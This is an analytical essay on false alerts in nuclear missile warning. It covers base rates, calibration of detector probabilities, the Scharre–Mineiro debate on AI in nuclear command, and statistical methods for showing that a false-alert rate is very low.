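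False-track software tries to make better use of data that the satellites already collect. Adding other sources can raise the limit on accuracy, because radar or intelligence may differ between a real attack and a false alarm when the infrared data do not. The Pentagon recently called for bids on AI tools that combine sources in this way. Peck quotes the Pentagon's complaint that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their models of threats current. Bidders have to show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Because that standard is relative, a tool could meet it while most of its alerts remained false.

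Software could also request new measurements. If two objects blur into one spot on a satellite's detector, a model can only estimate from that spot whether there are two, but a radar at another angle may detect them separately. Officers already do something like this when they call a sensor site. Software could choose the most informative measurement and request it within seconds.

New measurements could help a great deal. Suppose that a requested radar observation would confirm 99% of real attacks and only 5% of false alerts, a likelihood ratio of 19.8. Starting from the 1.1% precision of a threat assessment conference, one confirmation would raise the probability of attack to 19%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 82%. But two observations by one radar might share an error, as the five Soviet satellite detections of 1983 did. The radar also can't observe a missile until it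 comes within range, and better software can't shorten that wait.

### More sensitive sensors

Better software has to filter a growing number of false tracks. "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," Stengel told C4ISRNET. If a new sensor produced five times as many false tracks as the old one, a filter that removed 80% of them would leave operators with as many as before, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.

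The published counts suggest growth on that scale. Around 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year. Sodders's figure of 6,500 a month is 78,000 a year, nearly eight times the number of events of interest. An 80% cut would leave 15,600, still above the earlier level. The two categories may not match, so this is weak evidence of how fast false tracks have grown. But Marsh had also blamed more sensitive sensors for part of the rise in NORAD's display conferences.

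A more sensitive sensor doesn't have to cause more false alerts. Engineers could set it to filter out anything its predecessor would have missed, and it might measure the remaining objects in more detail, which would help a model classify them. But armed forces buy sensitive sensors to find faint missiles, so they are unlikely to filter out faint objects.

New sensors create another difficulty for software trained on old records. The Space Force has retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning architecture (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). False tracks from the new satellites may look different from those in the training data. Stengel said that developers would also have to add each new foreign weapon to the training scenarios. Until they do, the software might classify an unfamiliar missile as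 a false track.

### The improvement needed

The NORAD counts for 1977 to 1983 show roughly how far false alerts would have to fall. The table again assumes one attack a century and a 99% hit rate. An 86-fold cut in the false-alert rate is equivalent to 6.4 halvings.

| False alerts wanted | Precision | Cut from threat assessment conferences (0.857 a year) | Cut from display conferences on possible threats (142.7 a year) |
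|---|---|---|---|
| One a century | 50% | 86-fold, 6.4 halvings | 14,300-fold, 13.8 halvings |
| One in 1,000 years | 91% | 857-fold, 9.7 halvings | 143,000-fold, 17.1 halvings |
| One in 10,000 years | 99% | 8,570-fold, 13.1 halvings | 1.43 million-fold, 20.4 halvings |

If attacks come once in 1,000 years instead of once a century, each cut in the false-alert rate has to be ten times as large to reach the same precision, which takes 3.3 more halvings.

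The smallest of these cuts may be possible. Three successive reductions of 80% would cut false alerts by a factor of 5³ = 125, more than the factor of 86 needed at the second stage, and six would cut them by a factor of 15,625, enough for the first. But each reduction would have to remove 80% of the false alerts left by the earlier ones, and those are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

Reducing false alerts at the first stage may not reduce them at the second. Suppose software had removed 80% of the 999 display conferences on possible threats before anyone saw them, all from among the 993 that officers discarded anyway. That would have left 200 display conferences, of which officers would have discarded 194. The same six threat assessment conferences would have followed, and precision at that stage would still have been 1.1%.

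The causes of the second-stage alerts make this outcome fairly likely. Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, a perfect missile classifier would have prevented only the one caused by a falling rocket body. Software that could also predict at once where a Soviet training missile would land might have prevented another. The other two came from data-handling faults at NORAD. So even flawless classification and tracking would have at most halved the rate, from two a year to one.

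For the other halvings, engineers would have to find and repair faults, separate the sensors' computers and communications, and add new measurements. AI might help with each of these, for example by detecting that the data on one screen do not match the direct feed from a satellite. The biggest documented fall at the second stage was from two conferences a year to none between 1981 and 1983. Marsh attributes it to a change in procedure rather than better classification.

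This is some evidence that engineers and officers can greatly reduce false alerts, though three years without a conference is too short a period to tell whether the rate had fallen anywhere near one a century. The only evidence for AI in particular is a proof-of-concept study that found an 80% reduction at a stage below any of the conferences. Faults that affect every sensor's data would still limit how far the false-alert rate could fall.

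### The record in computer security

Computer security has a longer history of automated detectors facing a low base rate. In a 2000 paper on the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, the search for hostile activity on a network, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false-positive rate as well as a high hit rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) covers the same question for methods that look for unusual behaviour rather than known signatures of past attacks.

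Erbacher found that machine learning had done little to lower false-positive rates. Around 2000, no data-mining method had achieved a rate below 0.1%. By 2022, most machine-learning methods were still at about 1%, and only a rare exception reached 0.1%.

Erbacher applied such rates to a network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a real figure from 2011. At about 871 bytes a packet, that is roughly 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them raise a false alert, there are about 443,000 false alerts an hour. An analyst can examine twelve an hour, so the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

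A detector can look far more precise in testing than it would be in use if attacks are much more common in the test set than in reality. Erbacher cites one test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On such a set, a detector with a 0.37% false-positive rate and an assumed 99% hit rate would have a precision of 0.396 / (0.396 + 0.0022) = 99.4%. If 20 in every million cases were attacks (an invented but more realistic figure), its precision would be 0.5%.

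Progress is hard to measure because papers define "false alarm rate" differently. Erbacher found that some papers used it for the share of alerts that are false, and others for the share of attacks missed. Erbacher estimates that the rate has improved at best about tenfold in the roughly twenty years since Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data grew by more than that. That estimate looks generous, because Erbacher also puts the best methods' rate at about 0.1% at both the start and the end of that period.

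Security teams nevertheless receive far fewer alerts than these calculations suggest. In an industry survey that Erbacher quotes, 37% of the executives questioned reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour, and 52% of those alerts were false, which gives a precision of about 48%. Attacks on large companies are common, which raises precision, and products in use also rely on known signatures. Erbacher recommends more filtering before and after detection, such as removing repeated alerts and packets from verified connections.

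The comparison with missile warning is useful but loose. Missile warning is harder because its developers have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, while network defenders have many real intrusions. But intruders try to look like ordinary traffic, whereas sunlight and falling rocket bodies resemble missiles only by chance. The laws of motion also limit how a real missile can move, which makes false alerts easier to rule out. The review is also several years old, and current models are much more capable than the ones it covers. It is good evidence that adopting machine learning does not by itself make a field's detectors precise, but much weaker evidence of how low a false-positive rate today's models could reach.

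### Scharre and Mineiro on nuclear command

Two American defence specialists debated these questions in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (January 2025). The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its nuclear command, control and communications. Sarah Mineiro, who runs a consultancy and formerly worked in the Pentagon, spoke for the motion. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, spoke against it.

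Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere except in an automated decision to launch. She said that missile-warning sensors already used it, and that software should sort the data, identify objects and work out flight paths so that people have longer to think. The false-track figures support using software for sorting, since cutting false tracks from nine an hour to two gives operators more time for each track, even if most alerts are false.

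The gain in time for a President would be smaller. In Marsh's timings, the first report, evaluation and assessment together take three minutes. Software that made them instantaneous could double the time left in the best submarine case, from three minutes to six. In the worst case, the process would still take 13 minutes, longer than the 12-minute flight. Officers might do better to use the three minutes for another measurement, which could also lower the false-alert rate.

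Mineiro gave no false-alert rate, and her case does not need an 86-fold cut in false alerts as long as people keep treating most alerts as false. She also said that nuclear command was the one area where she would never accept risk, but acknowledged that some risk always remains. Refusing all risk would therefore rule out every warning system, with or without AI.

Scharre's main objection was that AI is too unreliable for work with no tolerance for failure. He guessed that a system might be right "maybe 80 percent of the time, maybe 90 percent". The effect of such an error rate would depend on how officers used the system. A stand-alone detector that wrongly reported an attack in 10% of ten-minute windows would give 5,256 false alerts a year, about 37 times as many as NORAD had at its first stage. Placed after the existing review as a filter, software that judged 90% of alerts correctly would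 cut false threat assessment conferences from 0.857 a year to 0.086 and raise precision from 1.1% to 9.4%. But the whole system would then miss 11% of real attacks instead of 1%.

He also argued that AI fails in unfamiliar situations and that no training data exist for nuclear war. This is a strong argument about the hit rate, which developers cannot measure on real attacks. It is weaker for ordinary false alerts, because peacetime produces tens of thousands of false tracks a year for a model to learn from. But the argument gets stronger as the false-alert rate falls, because once software has learned to discard common errors, the remaining ones are unusual, such as a misrouted test scenario, and rarely or never appear in the training data. A crisis could also cause new kinds of false alert that are not in peacetime records.

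Scharre's example of misplaced trust was the Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators were nominally in control but did not understand how it was behaving. People might trust a nuclear warning program in the same way if it had been right throughout peacetime. Scharre also warned that adversaries could fool a model with false signals or corrupt its training data. If a model otherwise gave one false alert a century, one successful deception a century would double that rate and lower precision from 50% to 33%.

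Scharre's claim that AI cannot take context into account has held up less well. He cited two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the 1983 alarm, that the satellite system was new and that the reported raid was small, and said an AI would simply do what it had been trained to do. But a likelihood ratio can include both facts, and AI forecasters now weigh political context about as well as professionals do. Developers would still have to foresee which facts matter, or give the model access to enough information to find them.

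Chris Andrews, a National Defense University fellow who questioned both speakers, pointed out that people had made dozens of nuclear mistakes without AI and asked Scharre what would change his mind. Scharre had no objection to simple automated checks. For anything more complex, he contrasted nuclear command with self-driving cars. Human drivers set a low standard, he said, and developers could improve the cars on the roads where they would operate. He doubted that safe self-driving cars could have been developed without the accidents that happened along the way, and he did not think nuclear command could tolerate any accidents.

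The same difficulty limits how many times developers could halve the rate of false alerts by learning from mistakes. At 0.857 false threat assessment conferences a year, they would have about nine to study in a decade, and after three halvings they would have about one. At a rate of one a century, a developer might work a whole career without seeing one.

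## What better-calibrated probabilities change

A detector can report a probability instead of a yes or no. In its call for bids, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for alerts with confidence scores, so an officer might see "2%" or "90%" instead of a bare alarm. The officer can take these scores at face value only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. A calibrated system can keep most of its alerts from being false at any base rate, but it misses some attacks as a result.

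### Two extreme detectors

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well a detector's scores separate attacks from everything else. A detector with no sensors could report the century example's base rate of 1 in 5,256,000 for every ten-minute window. Over 10,000 years, 100 of the 525.6 million windows would contain attacks, which matches the reported probability exactly. The detector would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would report the same probability whether or not an attack was under way.

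A second detector assigns a 60% probability of attack to every window that contains one and 50% to every window that doesn't. It ranks every attack window above all the others, so an alarm threshold of 55% would catch every attack with no false alarms. But its probabilities are badly wrong, because the actual attack rate is 100% in the windows given 60% and 0% in those given 50%.

The second detector is far more useful. An engineer could fix it by replacing 60% with 100% and 50% with 0%, but relabelling would not help the first, because recalibration changes the number attached to each score without adding information.

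A test on mathematics problems shows that a good ranking reveals little about calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and stated its chance for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the remaining 87. Its stated chances had an area under the ROC curve of 0.714, which means that if we pick one success and one failure at random, the model had given the success the higher chance about 71% of the time. This figure depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if the model had halved every one.

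### Correcting a score for the true base rate

Developers often train rare-event detectors on balanced data, because a model that sees one attack in five million cases can score well by never reporting one. The trained model then estimates probabilities as if half of all cases were attacks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular balancing method, explains that this makes the probabilities for the rare class too high. It cites a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues, who found that balancing strongly inflated the probabilities from logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Balancing did not improve how the model ranked cases, and moving the threshold would have had the same effect on hits and false positives. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's sample reported a measure of calibration.

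The correction follows from Bayes' theorem in odds form. The training prior has to come out and the true prior has to go in:

corrected odds = score's odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a model trained on half attacks and half non-attacks gives a window a score of 99.9%. The score's odds are 999 to 1, the training odds were 1 to 1, and the true prior odds in the century example are 1 to 5,255,999. The corrected odds are

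999 × (1 / 5,255,999) = 1 / 5,261

which is a probability of about 0.02%. The table applies the same correction to other scores, both for the century example and for the assumed crisis with a 1% chance of attack within thirty days. That crisis has 4,320 windows, so the prior in each is 1 in 432,000.

| Score after balanced training | Corrected, one attack a century | Corrected, 1% within a month |
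|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.019% | 0.23% |
| 99.99% | 0.19% | 2.3% |
| 99.9999% | 16% | 70% |
| 99.99999% | 66% | 96% |

A screen that rounded to one decimal place would show 100.0% for each of the last three rows.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) points out that the formula is exact only if balancing changes the share of each class but not the mix of examples within it. Discarding non-attacks at random meets this condition. SMOTE, the method in the review, does not, because it creates new rare cases by blending existing ones. In one experiment, the correction left the ranking unchanged and raised the calibration error slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a curve to actual outcomes cut the error to 0.026.

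Missile warning is closer to the SMOTE case because the training attacks are simulated. The corrected figure is therefore strictly the probability of an attack that looks like a simulated one. Developers don't have the real outcomes needed for the repair that worked in the experiment, or for Platt scaling, a common repair that fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes. Even where outcomes are plentiful, Phelps and Lizotte (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against using Platt scaling "without critical thought" after training examples have been randomly discarded.

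### What the officer reads

An officer who sees an uncorrected 99.9% will probably take it for the chance of an attack, but that would be correct only if half of all windows contained attacks. The base-rate fallacy is already built into the displayed number, so the officer can be misled without making any error in reasoning.

Professional training does not reliably prevent base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone, and the scan detects 85% of fractures and clears 75% of intact bones. A patient with a positive scan then has only about a 15% chance of a fracture. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes physicians who mistake a test's hit rate for the chance that a patient with a positive result is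 ill.

An officer who knows about base rates still needs to know whether the program has already applied one. Applying the correction a second time would turn a probability of 1 in 5,262 into about 1 in 28 billion.

Combining corrected figures from two detectors is just as easy to get wrong. In the century example, an alert from either of two independent detectors alone puts the odds of attack at 1 to 5,309. Multiplying those odds together gives 1 to 28 million, which wrongly implies that a second alert makes an attack less likely. Both figures already include the prior odds, so multiplying them counts the prior twice. The officer has to divide the product by the prior odds once, which gives 1 to 5.36.

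A display could avoid both errors by showing the likelihood ratio and the assumed base rate separately, which would also let officers change the base rate when a crisis began. Showing probabilities as counts may also help. *CogBias* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that people neglect base rates less when they see natural frequencies, such as "one attack in every 5,262 windows like this".

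### Exchanging false alerts for misses

Suppose the system raises an alert only when a calibrated probability of attack exceeds 50%. The share of alerts that are true equals the average probability at which they were raised, which must also exceed 50%. So most alerts are true, however rare attacks may be. A high enough threshold can therefore make false alerts rarer than attacks, contrary to the premise that nobody can.

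The detector in the century example gives only a yes or a no, and a yes means a 1 in 5,310 chance of attack. The new rule requires a probability above 50%, so the detector would never raise an alert. Over 10,000 years, this would eliminate 525,600 false alerts but also miss the 99 attacks that the detector would have caught under the old rule.

More evidence can raise the probability of an attack enough for a calibrated system to alert. When two independent detectors agree, that probability is only 16%, but when three agree it is 99.5%, so the system alerts and catches 97 attacks in 100. If 1% of false alarms have a cause shared by all the detectors, as assumed earlier, the probability when three agree is only 1.8%, and a calibrated system does not alert.

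A detector with graded scores falls between these cases. The next table assumes one attack a century and the same bell curves as earlier, with centres 5.4 standard deviations apart. It gives averages over 10,000 years, in which 100 attacks occur.

| Alert when the probability of attack exceeds | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 99.0 | 1.0 | 525,600 | 0.019% |
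| 0.1% | 87.0 | 13.0 | 4,690 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 75.8 | 24.2 | 629 | 10.8% |
| 50% | 44.1 | 55.9 | 6.9 | 86.5% |

Under the 50% rule, the detector produces a false alert about once in 1,450 years and misses more than half of all attacks. It caught about 60% of attacks at the threshold where true and false alerts are equally common overall. The 50% rule is stricter because even the weakest alert must be at least as likely to be true as false.

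Each step back up the table catches more attacks but adds more false alerts for each extra attack caught. Lowering the probability required for an alert from 50% to 1% catches about 32 more attacks and adds 622 false alerts, or roughly 20 per extra attack. The step from 1% to 0.1% adds about 360 per extra attack, and the last step, to the original threshold, adds about 43,000. Calibration is useful because it makes these ratios visible, but lowering them requires a detector that discriminates better between attacks and false alarms.

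Whether most alerts are true also depends on the base rate the program assumes. In the crisis with a 1% chance of attack within a month, the 50% rule would let the program alert on lower scores and catch 62% of attacks instead of 44%. But if the program assumed such a crisis when the true rate was still one attack a century, it would average 0.0062 true alerts and 0.0087 false ones a year. Only 0.0062 / (0.0062 + 0.0087) = 42% of alerts would then be true, although each came with a stated probability above 50%. The assumed rate in this example is about twelve times too high, and Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the risk in a single crisis differed by a larger factor.

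### Probabilities near one in a million

Developers usually check calibration by grouping predictions by probability and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the event occurred. With ten groups of equal width, the lowest covers 0 to 10%, so forecasts of 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 million fall in the same group. A model may therefore pass this check on rocket launches or other frequent events even if its smallest probabilities are wrong by any factor.

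A calibration error that is small for common events can also be large for rare ones. Suppose a model's odds are always the correct odds raised to the power 0.9. If the correct probability is 90%, the correct odds are 9 to 1 and the model's odds are 9^0.9 = 7.2 to 1, or 88%. Few tests would detect that difference. But for the prior in the century example, the correct probability is 1 in 5.3 million and the model outputs about 1 in 1.1 million, which is nearly five times too high.

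The usual summary measures don't help much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1, no attack counts as 0 and a lower score is better. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a standard way to split it:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + q(1 − q)

Here q is the base rate, and resolution measures how much outcomes in different groups of predictions differ from the average. A detector that always reports q has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores q(1 − q), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes.

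In the century example, the squared errors of a useless detector that always reports the base rate add up to 100.00 over 10,000 years. The century detector, which catches 99% of attacks, totals 99.98 when its probabilities are properly corrected. A detector that always reported ten times the base rate would total 100.0015. All three totals are the same when rounded to three figures.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns of this effect, in which rare events barely change the score and naive systems get better scores. Gross overconfidence does affect the score, however. If the century detector assigned an uncorrected 99.9% probability to every alert, the false alerts alone would add about 525,000 to the total.

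The Brier score's treatment of very low forecasts is more worrying. *The problem with the Brier score* gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 1 in 10. A forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 4, because its squared distance from the true probability is 0.01 rather than 0.0225. Forecasting the true probability still gives the best expected score, so the measure is not exactly wrong, but it is lenient towards zero. Zero is the worst error for a warning system, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so a program that started there would never report an attack, whatever its sensors detected.

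There are better ways to score estimates of rare events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how to estimate the chance that a small language model produces a particular unwanted output, when that chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their score penalizes a tenfold error about equally at every level of rarity, and users can set a heavier penalty for estimates that are too low. Which estimation method scored best depended on the penalty chosen. However, the score compares each estimate with a known true probability, so it can't be applied directly to nuclear attack, where nobody knows the true probability.

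### How well language models state probabilities

The latest tests of AI systems' stated probabilities used language models. These tests are poor evidence about a filter for missile tracks, which is a different kind of program trained on speeds and altitudes. They are more relevant to software that would merge sensor data with intelligence reports, or estimate an adversary's intentions before any launch.

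Even for language models, the record on calibration is patchy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It argues that methods for measuring calibration are ready to use but that researchers who don't specialise in calibration often don't apply them.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If this pattern carries over to attack warnings,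 a model would be most overconfident about the ambiguous alerts for which officers most wanted help. But a 200-question test is too small to check a probability of 1 in 5,000, let alone 1 in 5 million.

### Whether they use a base rate

Older models often ignored base rates. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people. Models under training still make this mistake. In *DIAG* (2026), one model had to work out which of two machines had made a defective part. It compared the machines' defect rates, 5% and 3%, but ignored how many parts each machine made. In the paper's follow-up exercise, the machine with the 5% defect rate makes only 1% of the parts. Comparing defect rates alone would give a 62.5% chance that this machine made the defective part, but the correct figure is 1.66%.

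The leading models now do much better on clearly stated problems. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a record of past cases and asked for the probability in a new one, and separately for the best decision given stated costs. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors when the cases had at most one feature. Such errors appeared as the number of features rose to three and five, mainly because the models got the probabilities wrong. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 chose the right action only 87% to 90% of the time even when it was given the probability.

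This is good evidence that a current model can do the arithmetic in the century example, but weaker evidence about real warning data, which have far more than five features. The probabilities in the test also went no lower than 1 in 50, which is about 100,000 times the century example's prior.

Models do worse when the evidence is messier. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) held a patient's record fixed, changed only the prior risk given to the model, in five steps from 10% to 90%, and found the models' updating unreliable. In the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models roughly followed Bayes' theorem, but the order of the evidence affected their answers even when they were instructed to use the theorem. Weak evidence presented after strong evidence sharply lowered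 the chance of conviction. In a warning centre, a strong satellite detection followed by a faint radar return should give the same probability as the same two signals in reverse order.

The source of the prior matters too. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models that a coin was biased and then showed them a series of flips. The models updated on the flips broadly as they should, and most of their error came from starting with a bad prior. The flips also outweighed the stated bias. If current models behave the same way, writing "attacks come once a century" in a prompt may not be enough to set the prior, and engineers would do better to apply it in ordinary code.

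Probabilities can be coherent and still be wrong. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people on forecasts of the 2020 US election. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, while people's often did not. But a program that gave 99.9% to an attack and 0.1% to no attack would also have probabilities that added up to 100%, however unlikely an attack was.

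Agreement between models does not necessarily add much evidence either. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, all five models scored close to perfect, and their remaining errors were concentrated in questions on Bayesian probability and changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, models from different families gave identical wrong answers. A commander who asked two companies' models about an alert could therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

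### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

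Greater knowledge did not always bring more caution. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, but Carbon answered 4.6% of all questions incorrectly (0.42 × 11%), compared with 2.1% for Argon (0.52 × 4%).

These rates come from questions that test recall of facts, with no sensor involved, so they are not false-positive rates for missile warning. They are more relevant to intelligence work like the report about the Chinese ship, where a chatbot gave a false account of the cargo. For every 100 questions that a model failed to answer correctly, an analyst would get about 4 wrong answers from Argon and 59 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

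## How a very low false-alert rate could be measured

If attacks come once a century, 99% of alerts can be true only if the system raises no more than about one false alert every 10,000 years. The obvious evidence that a system meets this standard would be a long period of operation without a false alert, so we need to know how long that period must be.

### The rule of three

If false alerts come independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when

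rT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3

T years without a false alert rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/T per year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/T or higher, T years without a false alert would happen at most one time in twenty.

A single false alert during the test raises the limit from 3/T to 4.74/T, which lengthens the test.

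| Rate to be shown | Years needed with no false alert | Years needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 300 | 474 |
| One in 1,000 years | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| One in 10,000 years | 30,000 | 47,400 |

A very low false-alert rate has to be measured over years of representative operation, with the same system in the conditions it will meet later. Strictly speaking, every major software upgrade restarts the count of years.

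The American record supports a weak limit. Barrett and colleagues' review suggests that there was no missile attack conference from about 1975 to 2013. If so, the upper limit on false conferences at that last stage is 3 / 38 = 0.079 a year, or about one every 13 years. With one attack a century, precision there would be at least 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.079) = 11%. This lower bound is far below 99%, and it depends on the public record being complete.

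For tests made up of separate trials, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), where c is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials show a failure rate below 10%, 299 show one below 1%, and 2,995 show one below 0.1%. Treating each ten-minute window as a trial does not shorten the test, because the detector would need about 1.6 billion clean windows, which again take 30,000 years. A simulator could generate that many windows quickly, but they would not meet the formula's assumption that trials come from the conditions of real use.

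A short test provides almost no evidence that a system's false-alert rate is very low. A system that averages one false alert a century has a 99% chance of getting through a year without one, and a system that averages one in 10,000 years has a 99.99% chance. A year without a false alert therefore favours the better system by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a general theorem of this kind about safety tests of AI models. For any cap on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the test prompts are.

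Engineers can better estimate a very low false-alert rate by analyzing the program's structure as well as testing it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines this analysis with random tests, which helps most when failures are rare but concentrated among particular inputs. NORAD's line checks before the 1980 repairs are a good candidate for this method. Analysis of the message format could have shown that one wrong digit turned a line check into an attack warning. Engineers would then have needed to know how often a digit went wrong, which they could have measured on thousands of identical circuits.

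### Replaying old data

Developers can also run a new program over years of recorded sensor data in far less time than the recording took. They can compare two programs on the same data and repeat the test after every change. But the current infrared satellites date from 2011, so their archive covers only about fifteen years. Even a replay with no false alerts would show only that the rate is below 3 / 15 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

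That limit also assumes that the developers have not already used the same records to correct the program. If they correct it each time the replay produces a false alert, the replay will eventually produce none, even if the program would still produce false alerts on new data.

An archive also cannot supply conditions that have not occurred. Sodders reports that the Space Force expects new satellites and a shifting geopolitical landscape to increase the number of tracks, and the old records contain none of those additional tracks. Sensor records also leave out the rest of the warning chain. A replay of the satellite and radar data from November 1979 and June 1980 would show no attack on either date, because the errors arose between the sensors and the screens. Engineers could instead replay the data through the live communications and displays, but that would put test data into a working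 warning system, which is how the November 1979 alert began.

Sodders also mentions a spacecraft designed to recreate scenarios and stimulate sensors on the ground and in space. It is meant for training, but something similar could test the sensors themselves under conditions missing from the archive. Such tests would still be limited to scenarios that somebody had thought of.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to set an upper limit on the chance that a system will fail in a way that testing has not revealed. Testers update the limit as they test and stop when it is low enough. In the simplest version, every input has to be drawn at random from one unchanging source. If testers assume nothing about that source, the only limit they can set in advance is 100%.

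An older method, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate is roughly the share of past failures whose kind has appeared only once. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had four different causes (a misread rocket body, a Soviet exercise, a test scenario and a faulty circuit), so the estimate is 4 / 4 = 100%. Four cases are far too few for a reliable figure, but they give no reason to think that NORAD had seen most of the ways its system could fail.

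### Misses

The rule of three also applies to missed missiles. The Space Force's false-track software missed none of the real tracks in its test, but the Space Force did not publish how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. There may have been only 83, in which case the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3 / 83 = 3.6%. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be 3 / 50,000 = 0.006%.

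The century example assumes a hit rate of 99%. To demonstrate that rate, a system would have to detect 299 real missiles in a row. The Space Force's figures imply 65 real events a year, so this would take about four and a half years. The missiles would also have to be reasonably independent trials. A barrage of 299 similar missiles in one night, on similar paths and in the same weather, would be much weaker evidence.

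For nuclear attacks the number of trials is zero, and the rule then gives no limit at all.

### One in 203,000 years from 16 days of data

Physicists searching for gravitational waves have nevertheless supported a far lower rate than any in the table above, using 16 days of data from two detectors running together. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as black hole collisions. The detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, belong to the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), and each uses lasers to compare the lengths of two arms four kilometres long. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) reported the first detection and estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in 203,000 years.

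Each detector picks up a lot of noise. A real gravitational wave reaches the two detectors within 10 milliseconds of each other, so the search accepts only pairs of signals less than 15 milliseconds apart. To find out how often noise alone produces such a pair, physicists add a much longer delay to one detector's time stamps and run the search again. The two signals from a real wave are then too far apart to be paired, so every pair found is a coincidence. A different delay gives a new set of coincidences from the same data.

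Abbott et al. did this on the order of ten million times, which produced the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise. The signal of 14 September 2015 was stronger than every coincidence in its class. They divided 608,000 by three because they had searched three classes of signal, which gives one in 203,000 years. (This three has nothing to do with the rule of three.)

Astronomers need time-shifting because they cannot shield a detector from gravitational waves. *Data analysis challenges in transient gravitational-wave astronomy* (2012) explains that they therefore have no data that they know to be pure noise. Missile-warning centres have decades of records without a nuclear attack, so they would use time-shifting only to extend those records.

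In the century example, each detector has 52.56 false alerts a year, and a year of data contains 52,560 windows. Shifting one detector's record past another's by every possible number of windows, with the end joined to the beginning, turns one year of data into 52,560 artificial years. Across those years, each false alert on one detector coincides exactly once with each false alert on the other, so there are 52.56 × 52.56 = 2,763 coincidences. The rate is 2,763 / 52,560 = 0.053 a year, or one in 19 years, which matches the result of multiplying the error rates.

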